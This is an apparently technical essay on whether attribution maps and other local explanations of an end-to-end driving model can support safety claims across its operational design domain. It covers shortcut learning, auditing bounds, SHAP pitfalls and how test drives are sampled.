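# From Explained Frames to Claims about a Driving Model's Whole Operational Design Domain

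## What a single explained frame shows and why a safety claim needs more

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that turns sensor input into a planned trajectory or a control command. For any one frame (one time step of that input), engineers can compute how much each part of the camera image contributed to the output. But a claim that the vehicle drives safely has to hold on every road and in all the weather, light and traffic in which the vehicle is allowed to drive itself. Thousands of explained frames may support such a claim, or may support much less than they appear to, depending on how engineers chose the frames, grouped them and tested what the groups seemed to show.

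### The model and its operating conditions

Automated vehicles traditionally used separate modules to detect surrounding objects, predict where they would go, plan a path and control the car to follow it. Engineers could test each module on its own. End-to-end learning replaces these modules with a single network, or joins them into one, and trains that network for the final driving task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) describes early systems that mapped a camera image straight to a steering command. Current systems may take in images from several cameras, lidar (laser ranging), radar, the car's own speed and acceleration, a detailed map and a route command such as "turn left". They output steering and throttle values, or a trajectory for the next few seconds.

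*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examines a common design in which the network scores many candidate trajectories on collision avoidance, drivable area, traffic lights and progress, then uses the best-scoring one as the plan. Many of these models learn by imitation, with training adjusting the network until its output matches what a human driver did in recorded drives. The recordings contain the driver's actions but not the reasons for them, which causes much of the trouble with shortcuts.

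An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, which can include limits on place, time of day, weather, road type and traffic. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) treats the ODD as a subset of all the surroundings a vehicle could meet. It distinguishes this subset, which can be infinite, from the ODD specification, the finite list of statements that defines it.

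The California DMV (2023), the state's vehicle regulator, gave Mercedes-Benz a permit that allowed its DRIVE PILOT system to drive only on highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. The permit ruled out city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. This specification fits in two sentences, but it still allows light rain with a low sun behind it, a motorcycle squeezing between two queues of traffic, a truck with a road scene painted on its doors, and any combination of these.

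Regulators have begun to ask manufacturers for an argument that covers the whole domain. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation rests on a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer must demonstrate that the risk is not unreasonable. A draft UN technical regulation, which the law firm Sidley analysed in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ties that argument to the system's intended conditions by requiring the manufacturer to show that it has validated the system sufficiently for them. A manufacturer that included evidence about what its model relies on would have to show how that evidence supports the argument.

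### Tracing one output back to the input

A local explanation says why the model gave its output for one particular input. For images, it is usually an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its contribution and appears as a coloured overlay on the picture. The scores have to refer to a single number, but a planned trajectory consists of many, so anyone explaining a driving model must first pick one number to explain, such as the predicted collision score of the chosen trajectory.

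Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, produces such a map by going through the network backwards. A neural network consists of layers of units. On the way forward, unit *i* sends each unit *j* in the next layer its own activation *a* multiplied by the weight *w* of their connection, and *j* adds up what arrives. On the way back, the output score becomes the relevance *R* of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

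$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h\,w_{hj}}\; R_j$$

The fraction is unit *i*'s share of the total input to unit *j*. The outer sum is needed because *i* may feed into several units and receives relevance from each. Analysts repeat this step layer by layer back to the pixels. Each unit passes on exactly the relevance it received, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores add up to the output score.

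An output unit that scores the need to brake might have two inputs. One responds to the car ahead, with activation 3 and weight 2, and contributes 6. The other responds to a road sign, with activation 1 and weight 2, and contributes 2. The output is 8. The rule gives the car 6/8 of 8, which is 6, and the sign 2/8 of 8, which is 2, so the shares at an output unit equal the contributions. If the same unit were deeper in the network and received a relevance of 4 from above, the car would get 3 and the sign 1. If the sign's weight at the output unit were −2 instead, the output would fall to 4, the car would keep its 6, and the sign would get −2 because it counted against braking.

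The plain rule works poorly when contributions almost cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 60 and −59, which still add up to 1 but make a useless map. Working versions of LRP therefore modify the rule, in different ways for different layers. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) derives exact conservation of relevance for networks without biases, which are constants that a unit adds whatever its input. Biases can absorb some of the total relevance.

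Other methods provide slightly different information. A gradient map scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed a little, so it describes the output's slope rather than its value. Shapley values, from game theory, average a feature's effect over all possible combinations of the other features, and the analyst has to decide what an "absent" feature looks like. A counterfactual is a copy of the input changed just enough to flip the model's decision.

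The explanation of a frame can vary substantially with the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading attributions as causes. Most methods compute an association relative to some reference input, whereas a causal claim is about how the output would change if someone changed the feature. For driving, Motzkus and Bernhard point out another limit, which is that a map shows where in the image the evidence lay but not what the network has learned to represent there.

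### Shortcuts and the horse that could count

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was getting the answers from his trainer's reactions. Machine-learning researchers borrowed his name for Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model gets the right output by relying on a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany that output in the collected data.

The standard example, which also involves horses, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed LRP maps for two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy in categories such as "horse". The neural network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's lay on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth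 of the horse photographs carried a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. Cutting the tag out sharply lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

Test accuracy had not revealed the problem, because the test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) write that misleading correlations generally persist in the validation and test data, and that performance drops only when the model is used in surroundings where the cue has changed or disappeared.

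Imitation learning is especially prone to this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a constructed example of a model whose camera image includes the dashboard. A brake indicator there lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on. It then fails on the road, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game. Of two otherwise identical driving models, the one that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance of the other and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38 on average.

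The problem persists seven years later. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists a driving policy that receives its own speed as input and learns that a stopped car stays stopped as one of the problem's best-known forms. Some fixes address individual cases and others require querying an expert during training, but no one has shown that a fix for one case also works for another.

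### What a clean frame leaves open

Someone who looks at a single frame can miss a shortcut that a planner has learned. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner of the same name by imitation in the driving simulator CARLA. The planner receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so they could move or delete individual objects. In the simulator's construction sites, a warning sign stands in front of a row of cones. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the obstacle were in its own lane. When they removed the cones and left the sign standing in the lane, it failed to react. The planner had learned a fixed response to the cones and did not use the sign, which was the main warning.

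Suppose an examiner explains one frame in which this planner follows a car along an open road, and the relevance falls on the car ahead, as it should. The frame contains no cones, so its explanation could not have shown how the planner responds to them, however accurate the attribution method. The same goes for the horse classifier. Four out of five horse photographs carry no source tag, so explaining one of those could not have shown how the classifier responds to the tag.

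A frame that contains the cue can look just as free of defects. In an ordinary construction site, the cones and the sign stand together and the planner steers round both, so relevance on the cones looks like a sensible response to an obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the defect only because they compared the scene with an altered copy. The defect's importance also depends on the safety claim. DRIVE PILOT's permit excluded construction zones, so a flaw like this would hardly affect a claim about the domain it covered, but it could invalidate a claim about city driving.

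In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar results when they audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that takes in camera images, on recorded city driving. They removed the detected road users and objects one at a time from the planner's internal representation, measured how far the planned path moved, and used geometry, speed and object type to judge which of them could physically affect the car. On average, objects that could affect the car had 9.5 times the influence of objects that could not. Yet in individual frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a genuine cause did, so an examiner who looked at only a few frames might see either pattern.

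### One input at a time, or the model as a whole

A local explanation describes how a model handles a single input. Global methods describe the model as a whole, for example by constructing the input that most strongly activates a given unit, or by measuring the model's sensitivity to a human-defined concept. A benchmark score also describes the whole model, but it measures only how well the model performs, not what it relies on.

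Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) showed in *Driving on Memory* that a planner can score above 90 out of 100 on a driving benchmark without receiving any information about the other cars. They took a strong camera-based planner and replaced its camera input with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. The altered planner received the road layout and the car's own motion but nothing about current traffic. On the first version of the widely used benchmark NAVSIM, it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original planner with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The drop in score from driving on memory was much larger on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the planner's actions change what happens next, so the small drop on NAVSIM is partly due to the benchmark itself.

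Averaging many attribution maps does not solve the problem either. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a classifier that relied on the wheelhouse in some ship photographs and on the sails or the bow in others. The average of all the maps highlights the centre of the image, which does not describe any individual decision. An average would also hide a shortcut active in a small share of frames. Reading the maps one by one would keep the shortcut visible, but a fleet produces too many maps for people to read, and someone who has looked at two hundred has no obvious way to summarise them.

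Aggregation is meant to provide a middle ground between the single map and the average. It groups similar local explanations, as spectral relevance analysis does with attribution maps, so that an examiner can inspect a handful of apparent strategies and see how many frames belong to each. If cones or a building facade drive the output in one frame out of three hundred, those frames might form a small group, but only if the sample contains them and the clustering separates them from the rest.

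An examiner who wants to use explained frames to support a safety claim has to start with the wording of the claim, which determines which conditions count and what local explanations could logically support. The examiner then chooses drives and frames, and groups the frames by attribution map or by the concepts active inside the network. A grouping method deserves trust only after it has recovered shortcuts that researchers planted on purpose. A suspicious group is still a guess until someone changes the input or an internal unit and sees the output change. The frames also have to cover the ODD, including its rarer combinations of conditions. If the search finds no shortcuts, the examiner must work out how common a shortcut could be and still have been missed, and word the claim to match.

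## Stating the claim and what local explanations can logically support

An examiner who writes "the model uses a shortcut" may mean that it did so once or that it does so on a tenth of all journeys. "We found no shortcuts" is just as ambiguous, because it may refer only to the frames examined or to every road in the ODD. One good frame can settle some of these claims, but others remain unsettled even after a million frames.

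### The traffic light and the car ahead

Suppose a manufacturer has trained an end-to-end model for city driving and recorded 400 test drives of 30 minutes each, or 200 hours in total. Engineers explain the speed that the model plans for two seconds ahead, using one frame per second, which gives 1,800 explained frames per drive and 720,000 in all. In attribution maps from junctions, one engineer notices that much of the relevance lies on the car ahead and little on the traffic light. She suspects that the model infers the light's state from that car, treating the light as green if the car drives on and red if it stops.

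The engineer suspects that the model also uses the car ahead as a substitute for the traffic light. This cue is right nearly every time, so a model trained by imitation could match its recordings by using it. The cue fails when the car ahead crosses just after the light turns red, or stops at a green light to let out a passenger. The maps cannot confirm the suspicion, because a car ahead is also a good reason to slow down.

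Real planners have a comparable habit of relying on the car's own speed, which keeps a stopped car stopped. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) points out that this habit could be fatal at high speed, because the planner may keep going when an obstacle suddenly appears.

A good benchmark score would not remove the suspicion either. One experiment in *DriveZero* (2026) added a training objective against running red lights. The planner's rate of red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of its scores on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, also fell. The nuPlan scores do not count red-light violations, so they could not reflect the improvement.

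### Four claims of different strength

Every claim about shortcuts depends on what "relies" means. A workable definition is that the model relies on a shortcut in a frame if changing the cue, while leaving every valid reason unchanged, would change the plan. In the example, the engineers might find a frame where the car ahead is running a red light and the model plans to follow it. If they erase the car from the image and the model then plans to stop, they have confirmed that it relied on a shortcut in that frame, because a car driving away is not a valid reason to cross on red.

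The prevalence of a shortcut is the share of driving in the ODD during which the model relies on it. With these two definitions, an examiner can distinguish four claims.

| Claim | In the example | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model uses a shortcut somewhere in the ODD | At some junction it takes the light's state from the car ahead | One confirmed case | Only a check of every possible frame, or a mathematical proof about the network |
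| Named prevalence: it uses a named shortcut on a given share of driving | It does this on 4% of driving | Strictly, only a complete count; a random sample gives an estimate with a margin of error | An estimate whose margin excludes the stated share |
| Ceiling: it uses shortcuts of any kind on at most a share *p* of driving | Shortcuts of all kinds affect at most 0.1% of driving | Strictly, again a complete count; a random sample can support it if the search would also notice shortcuts that nobody had thought of | Enough confirmed cases in a random sample to put the share above *p* |
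| Absence: it uses no shortcut anywhere in the ODD | No frame in the ODD would reveal one | Only a check of every possible frame, or a mathematical proof about the network | One confirmed case |

The absence claim negates the existence claim, so one confirmed case proves existence and refutes absence. Gerstenecker and colleagues needed only altered construction-site scenes to show that their planner misused the cones. The case must lie inside the ODD and include a change to the input, because relevance on the car ahead would look much the same in a model that was only keeping its distance.

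Clean frames, however, cannot prove that the claim holds across the whole ODD. A model might misread the light only when the car is behind a white van with low sun on its rear doors. If none of the 720,000 frames contains that scene, this model and a flawless one could produce identical records. More frames would cover more scenes, but no finite sample can cover the endless scenes the ODD allows.

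A stated prevalence needs a clear denominator. Suppose a traffic light governs the lane, with a car ahead, in 4% of driving, or 28,800 of the explained frames, and the model uses the shortcut in all of them. The prevalence is 4% of driving but 100% of the relevant junction frames. Prevalence also differs from the error rate. If the car and the light disagree in one of every 200 such frames, the shortcut misleads the model in 144 frames and gives the right answer in the other 28,656. Someone who checks only the outputs could notice the problem in just those 144 frames, while explanations could in principle reveal it in all 28,800, which is the main reason to collect them.

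The ceiling claim contains an ambiguity that matters in a safety case. It could mean that no single shortcut exceeds the share *p*, or that all of them together stay below it. Forty shortcuts, each active on a different 0.1% of driving, satisfy the weaker reading for *p* = 0.1% but together affect 4% of driving. The stronger reading is the useful one:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\text{the model relies on some shortcut in frame } x\big]\le p$$

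Here μ is the distribution of frames that driving in the ODD produces. Engineers can test the role of the car ahead in any frame by erasing it and observing the result. They have no such test for a shortcut that nobody has imagined, so the ceiling can be no more reliable than the search is at detecting unexpected shortcuts. The statistical bound on *p* applies in addition to this limitation.

### What a finite set of explanations can exclude

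However, the engineers have more than 720,000 outputs and an explanation for each, and one might expect these to restrict what the model can do in frames that nobody recorded. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this expectation into a mathematical question in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with every function the model could be, given what the user knows about it. The output at one point rules out some of these functions, and the explanation at that point may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it also narrows the range of outputs that the remaining functions could give at other, randomly drawn points.

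For rich classes of functions, common explanations fail this test. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, and SHAP values, a widely used form of Shapley values, are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The proof for gradients takes any function that gives the right output at the explained point and bends it inside a tiny neighbourhood of that point until its gradient matches the explanation. The function's outputs at the other points don't change, so the explanation rules out none of them.

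Günther and colleagues then proved that the same holds for any finite number of explanations, because one can change the function around each explained point separately. Without further knowledge of the model, 720,000 gradient maps therefore rule out no more behaviour on other inputs than the outputs alone do.

The result is limited for driving because it concerns tabular data and covers only what a user can exclude with certainty. A random sample supports conclusions that hold with high probability, but the researchers leave that weaker standard to future work. Certainty is still the right standard for an absence claim. The theorem also does not literally cover networks of known architecture and size, which are a much smaller class than all differentiable functions.

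They also showed that gradients would be informative if there were a known limit on how fast the gradient can change from one point to the next. Many networks have no such limit, because their units switch on abruptly and the gradient jumps where they do. An engineer who wants to reason from one map to its neighbours would have to establish some form of stability separately.

### How many frames it takes to check an explanation

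We can infer more about other frames from an explanation if it comes with a stated range in which it should hold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, include this range in their definition of a local explanation. For a model *f* with two possible outputs, such as "brake" and "do not brake", a local explanation at a frame *x* consists of a region *R* of inputs around *x* and a simple rule *g* that should reproduce the model's output inside that region. For the city model, the region might be all frames with a red light less than 40 metres away, and the rule might be "brake".

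Several popular methods fit this form. Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the output stays mostly constant, gives a box-shaped region and a constant rule. Gradient methods implicitly give a small ball around the input and a linear rule.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of frames in its region for which the rule is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[\,g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\,\big]$$

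If the model fails to brake in 3 of every 100 frames in the red-light region, the local loss is 0.03. The auditor then picks a tolerance γ, say 0.05, and asks what share of all frames have explanations with a local loss of γ or more. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this share over an average because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

Shrinking the region makes a low loss easy to achieve. A region that contains only the explained frame has zero loss, but its rule doesn't apply to any other frame. The region's size therefore matters, and the natural measure is the probability that a random frame falls inside it. The locality λ is the smallest such probability over all explained frames.

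The auditor in this framework receives randomly drawn frames, the model's outputs and the explanations, but cannot run the model. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other frames from the region that explanation covers. If a frame has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in that region, the auditor needs about a million more draws on average to get a second one. Even if the 720,000 frames were independent draws, which they are not because frames from the same drive resemble each other, the expected number of other frames in the region would be 0.72, with a 49% chance of none. A single extra frame would show only that the rule held once. Telling a local loss of 3% from one of 10% takes at least a hundred frames from the same region.

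An auditor might hope to get round this by pooling the evidence, combining one extra frame from each of many regions instead of collecting many frames in one. The lower bound in the paper rules this out as a general solution. For any auditing procedure and almost any data distribution, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure gets the share of bad explanations wrong, with probability at least one third, whenever the number of frames satisfies

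$$n\;\le\;\frac{c_0}{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1-c_1\eta}$$

Here ε₁ is the allowed error in the tolerance γ, ε₂ is the allowed error in the estimated share, η is the larger of the two, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small errors, the exponent is close to 1, so the required number of frames grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This is true even when every explanation is just a box with a constant rule. The proof constructs models for which a few frames from one region carry no information about which model produced them, so pooling such frames across regions does not help.

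The upper bound shows that the dependence on λ is about right. The auditor splits the frames in two and checks the explanations from one half against the outputs in the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this works with

$$n\approx\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

The formula gives about a million frames, or 280 hours of driving at one frame per second, when γ and both errors are 0.1 and each region holds at least 1% of the probability. If the minimum is one millionth of the probability instead, it gives ten billion frames, or more than 300 years of driving.

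These figures indicate scale only, and they matter less than how the requirement grows as the regions shrink. The lower bound describes the worst case, and the constant in its proof is so small that, for a λ of one millionth, the minimum number of frames the theorem proves necessary is below a million.

How small the regions are for real driving models is an open question. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed a simple example with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other output on the remaining two. Any linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere then either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or has a region with probability at most 3^(1−*d*), where *d* is the number of input dimensions. This bound is already below one millionth at 14 dimensions, and a camera image has hundreds of thousands. But road images fill only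 a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the researchers argue that image explanations have tiny regions but did not measure them.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) also supports the negative result. It studies how many examples are needed to estimate the average output in the neighbourhood of each point, which for constant rules amounts to the same auditing problem. The number of examples grows with the size of the largest set of points that lie outside each other's neighbourhoods and each have a neighbour with the opposite output. If the size of such sets is unlimited, no amount of data guarantees a good estimate. Many small, separate regions produce this situation.

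### What access to the model changes

A manufacturer can reply that it owns the model, so its engineers do not have to wait for a second frame to fall in the same region. They can make one by altering the first frame, then run the network on it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept this point and conclude that the only way forward is to give auditors more access to the model.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) develops such a check. Its algorithm looks for the largest cube around an explained input in which the explanation stays accurate to a chosen standard. It queries the model at points drawn from a candidate cube, then tries a larger cube if the explanation meets the standard at every point and a smaller one if it doesn't. With *Q* uniformly drawn queries, the probability of overestimating the explanation's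 worst accuracy in the cube by more than a chosen margin is at most *e*^(−*QF*), where *F* is the share of the cube in which accuracy is within that margin of the worst. If *F* is 0.001, 5,000 queries keep this probability below 1%.

The guarantee covers only the cube, which can be very small. In a synthetic test where the correct half-width was 1 divided by the number of inputs, the algorithm found widths close to 0.1 for 10 inputs and somewhat below 0.0001 for 10,000. How much the cube shrinks depends on the function, and this test used a simple one. For camera images, random points in a small cube are copies of the same frame with faint noise. Testing them can show that an explanation holds under that noise, but not whether it holds at the next junction.

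Engineers could instead generate realistic frames with a simulator or an image editor, but to estimate a local loss they would have to produce each kind of frame as often as it occurs when driving in the ODD. Bressan and colleagues found that estimating neighbourhood averages can be impossible even for someone who knows the model's output at every point, because the averages also depend on how often each input occurs. Access to the model doesn't make representative inputs any easier to obtain. This difficulty matters a great deal for the named prevalence and the ceiling, but hardly matters for an existence claim, which needs only one confirmed case from anywhere in the ODD.

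When there is already a specific suspicion to test, querying the model is also more reliable than reading its attribution scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference data. Second, if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input.

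Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably rich classes of models, someone who sees only these scores cannot in general do better than guessing whether the output responds to a small change in a feature. A score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. This is a worst-case theorem, but they also observed failures on eight standard datasets, and found that running the model many times with the feature changed could do better. For the city model, the change would be erasing the car ahead.

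### What an average over all frames can hide

The locality theorems do not cover Shapley values, because these come with neither a region nor a simple rule that an auditor could check. Analysts also use them in a way that seems to avoid the problem of single frames. They compute each feature's SHAP value for many inputs, average the absolute values, and treat features with a small average as unimportant. The engineers with 720,000 frames might be tempted to summarize them with such a ranking.

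One weakness is that averaging dilutes rare effects, as it does with attribution maps. Suppose the city model responds correctly to traffic lights except when low sun washes them out, when it follows the car ahead instead. This happens in 720 frames, and in each one, seeing that car cross the stop line adds 8 metres per second to the planned speed. The feature contributes nothing in the other 719,280 frames, so its average contribution is 0.008 metres per second. A harmless smear on the lens that shifts the planned speed by 0.05 metres per second in every frame has an average six times larger. Someone who drops the lowest-ranked features would drop the one that takes the car through red lights. The largest contribution in any frame, or a count of frames where the contribution exceeds 1 metre per second, would have exposed it.

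A less obvious weakness would remain even if the engineers looked at every value separately. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero for every input that occurs in the data while the output still depends on it. Their example uses data on a ring and a function that they found by computer search. A smaller example with the same property fits the city model. It has two features, the light and the behaviour of the car ahead, and the entries are planned speeds in metres per second:

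| | Car ahead drives on | No car ahead | Car ahead stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 8 | 10 | (16) |
| Red light | (8) | 2 | 0 |

The two combinations in brackets never occur in the recordings, because the car ahead always obeys the light. The other four occur equally often, and the model looks sensible on them. It drives a little slower behind another car than on an open road, and it brakes for red. But if a car ahead runs a red light, the model follows it at 8 metres per second.

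In the frame where the light is green and the car ahead drives on, an analyst computes the SHAP value of that car's behaviour by comparing average planned speeds. The average over the recordings is 5. With the car's behaviour fixed at "drives on" and the light drawn at random from the recordings, the average is 8. With the light fixed at green and the car's behaviour drawn at random, it is 11, and with both fixed it is 8. Revealing the car's behaviour before the light raises the average from 5 to 8, a contribution of +3. Revealing it after the light lowers the average from 11 to 8, a contribution of −3. The SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, which is 0.

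The same calculation gives 0 for the other three recorded combinations. Yet the car ahead does affect the plan, since at a green light the model plans 8 with a car and 10 without. The calculation mixes features from different frames, so it includes the two combinations that never occurred. The model's strange outputs for those two combinations cancel the dependence visible in the recordings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose a fix. Before computing SHAP values, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table independently, so that every value of one feature can occur with every value of the others. They call the resulting combinations the extended support. A feature's SHAP values are zero everywhere on this set if and only if the function does not depend on the feature there. In the example, shuffling turns a quarter of the rows into frames in which the car and the light disagree,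 and the average absolute SHAP value of the car ahead rises from 0 to 1.5 metres per second.

The guarantee is weaker when the average is small but not zero. If the output lies between 0 and 1, there are *d* features, and the average on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than *d*²ε. With two features and an average of 0.001, that error is below 0.004. With a million pixel values, the average would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴ to guarantee an error under 0.01. The error is also an average, so it can be small even if the model depends strongly on the feature in very few frames.

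Shuffling suits planners that take a list of objects as input, such as PlanT 2.0. With camera input, it would build each image from pixels of different frames, and the model's response to such noise has little to do with driving.

### How hard global explanations are to compute

Local explanations and their averages leave much open, so one could try to explain the whole network at once. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard local and global explanations are to compute. Its basic notion is a sufficient set of features. A set is locally sufficient if fixing its features at their current values fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. Locally, a feature is redundant if removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set, and necessary if every sufficient set contains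 it. A feature is globally redundant or globally necessary if it meets the corresponding local condition for every input.

For neural networks with a standard type of unit and inputs that are either 0 or 1, the results are mixed:

| Question about the network | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
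| Is this feature redundant? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means a computer can answer reasonably fast even for large networks. For a coNP-complete question, a "no" has short evidence that anyone can check quickly, but no known method confirms a "yes" quickly in every case. As far as anyone knows, the classes Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are harder still.

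For a network, finding a small set that is sufficient for all inputs is easier than finding one that is sufficient for a single input. This is because the network has exactly one minimal globally sufficient set, whereas a single input can have exponentially many minimal locally sufficient sets to search through. The global problem is also easier for decision trees, but for simple linear models the local problem is easy and the global one is coNP-complete.

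The question of whether a feature is redundant closely parallels the claims about shortcuts. Two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different outputs show that it is not globally redundant, and a confirmed case provides such a pair. Showing that the feature is redundant requires ruling out every such pair. Existence claims are easy to check once someone has found the evidence, but absence claims are hard to establish even with the complete network and no need to sample any roads.

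A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable for a given network. Bassan and colleagues point out that a formal verification tool, which searches for a mathematical proof about a network, could find the minimal global set in a number of calls proportional to the number of features, though each call may take very long on a large network. A proof that the model ignores some feature for all inputs would establish absence for that feature throughout the ODD. Failure to find one would prove little, because the pair of inputs that rules out the proof might include one that no road could produce. For camera images, the engineers could not pose the question directly, because "the car ahead" occupies different pixels in every frame.

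The difficulty largely disappears if "all inputs" means all inputs in a fixed dataset. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relaxed the definition so that a set of features only has to determine the output with a chosen probability. They proved that finding a minimal global set then takes polynomial time for any model that is itself fast to run, while the local version remains hard for neural networks. Under their definition, a set is sufficient to the extent that recorded inputs with the same values for those features also get the same output. A scene in which a car runs a red light therefore cannot count against any set if it never occurs in the 720,000 frames.

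## Choosing which drives and frames to explain

A prevalence is a share of driving, so the engineers with the city model have to say which driving they mean. A count of their 720,000 explained frames is limited in what it can show, because the frames come from 400 test drives planned for other purposes and most look nearly the same as the frame a second earlier.

### The driving that the claim is about

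The target population is the driving that the vehicle will do in its ODD after release. The ODD specification lists the conditions that may occur but not how often they do, so it does not define this population. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an ODD from recorded data. Their method merges repeated observations of the same condition, so the number of visits to a condition does not affect the ODD's boundary.

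A safety estimate, however, needs those frequencies. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which concerns a warning system for taxiing aircraft, defines a model's failure probability as

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_x \mathbf{1}[f(x)\text{ is wrong}]\;\Pr(x)$$

where Pr(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs in operation, and the indicator **1** is 1 when the response is wrong and 0 otherwise. The prevalence of a shortcut depends on these frequencies in the same way, so the same model in the same ODD can have one prevalence in a commuter shuttle and another in a taxi that works at night.

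The frequencies also need a unit, such as time or distance. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares a driving model's written reasoning with its actions, records ten steps per second, so ten seconds at a red light produce 100 steps and two seconds of cruising produce 20. The benchmark averages over one-metre stretches of road rather than over steps, so that waiting doesn't dominate the results.

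The choice of time, distance or encounters as the unit can change the result severalfold. In the city model's recordings, the 28,800 frames with a traffic light and a car ahead make up 4% of driving time. If the car averages 2 metres per second in those frames and 8 overall, they make up only 1% of the distance. If each approach lasts 12 seconds, they make up 2,400 encounters. Time is convenient for a claim about all driving, because the recordings have a fixed frame rate. Encounters are better for a claim about behaviour at traffic lights, because a long wait then counts only once.

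Crash statistics are usually reported per mile or kilometer driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles, and warns that dividing crashes by miles is not enough because the comparison must also account for geography, road type, operating conditions and the ODD. For the same reason, a count of shortcuts needs a denominator that matches the conditions in which they were counted.

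### Why test drives differ, and what reweighting can repair

Test engineers often choose routes with difficult junctions and go back to places where the previous software version failed. A campaign that runs from April to September records no driving in snow. When a safety driver takes over early, the frames don't show how the model would have recovered by itself. Some vehicles save data only when a trigger such as hard braking fires, so the dataset leaves out uneventful driving.

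Recordings from ordinary drivers have their own biases. In *BATON* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving with driver assistance, five of the 150 drivers supplied 31.3% of the hours, while 80 contributed less than half an hour each.

Even the day of the test makes a difference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, followed one fixed software version through about 90,000 road-test scenarios a day. The rate of uncomfortable driving events rose from 1.10% on the first day to 1.15% and 1.18% on the next two days. Using the first day's rate for those two days would have given errors of 4.21% and 6.49%.

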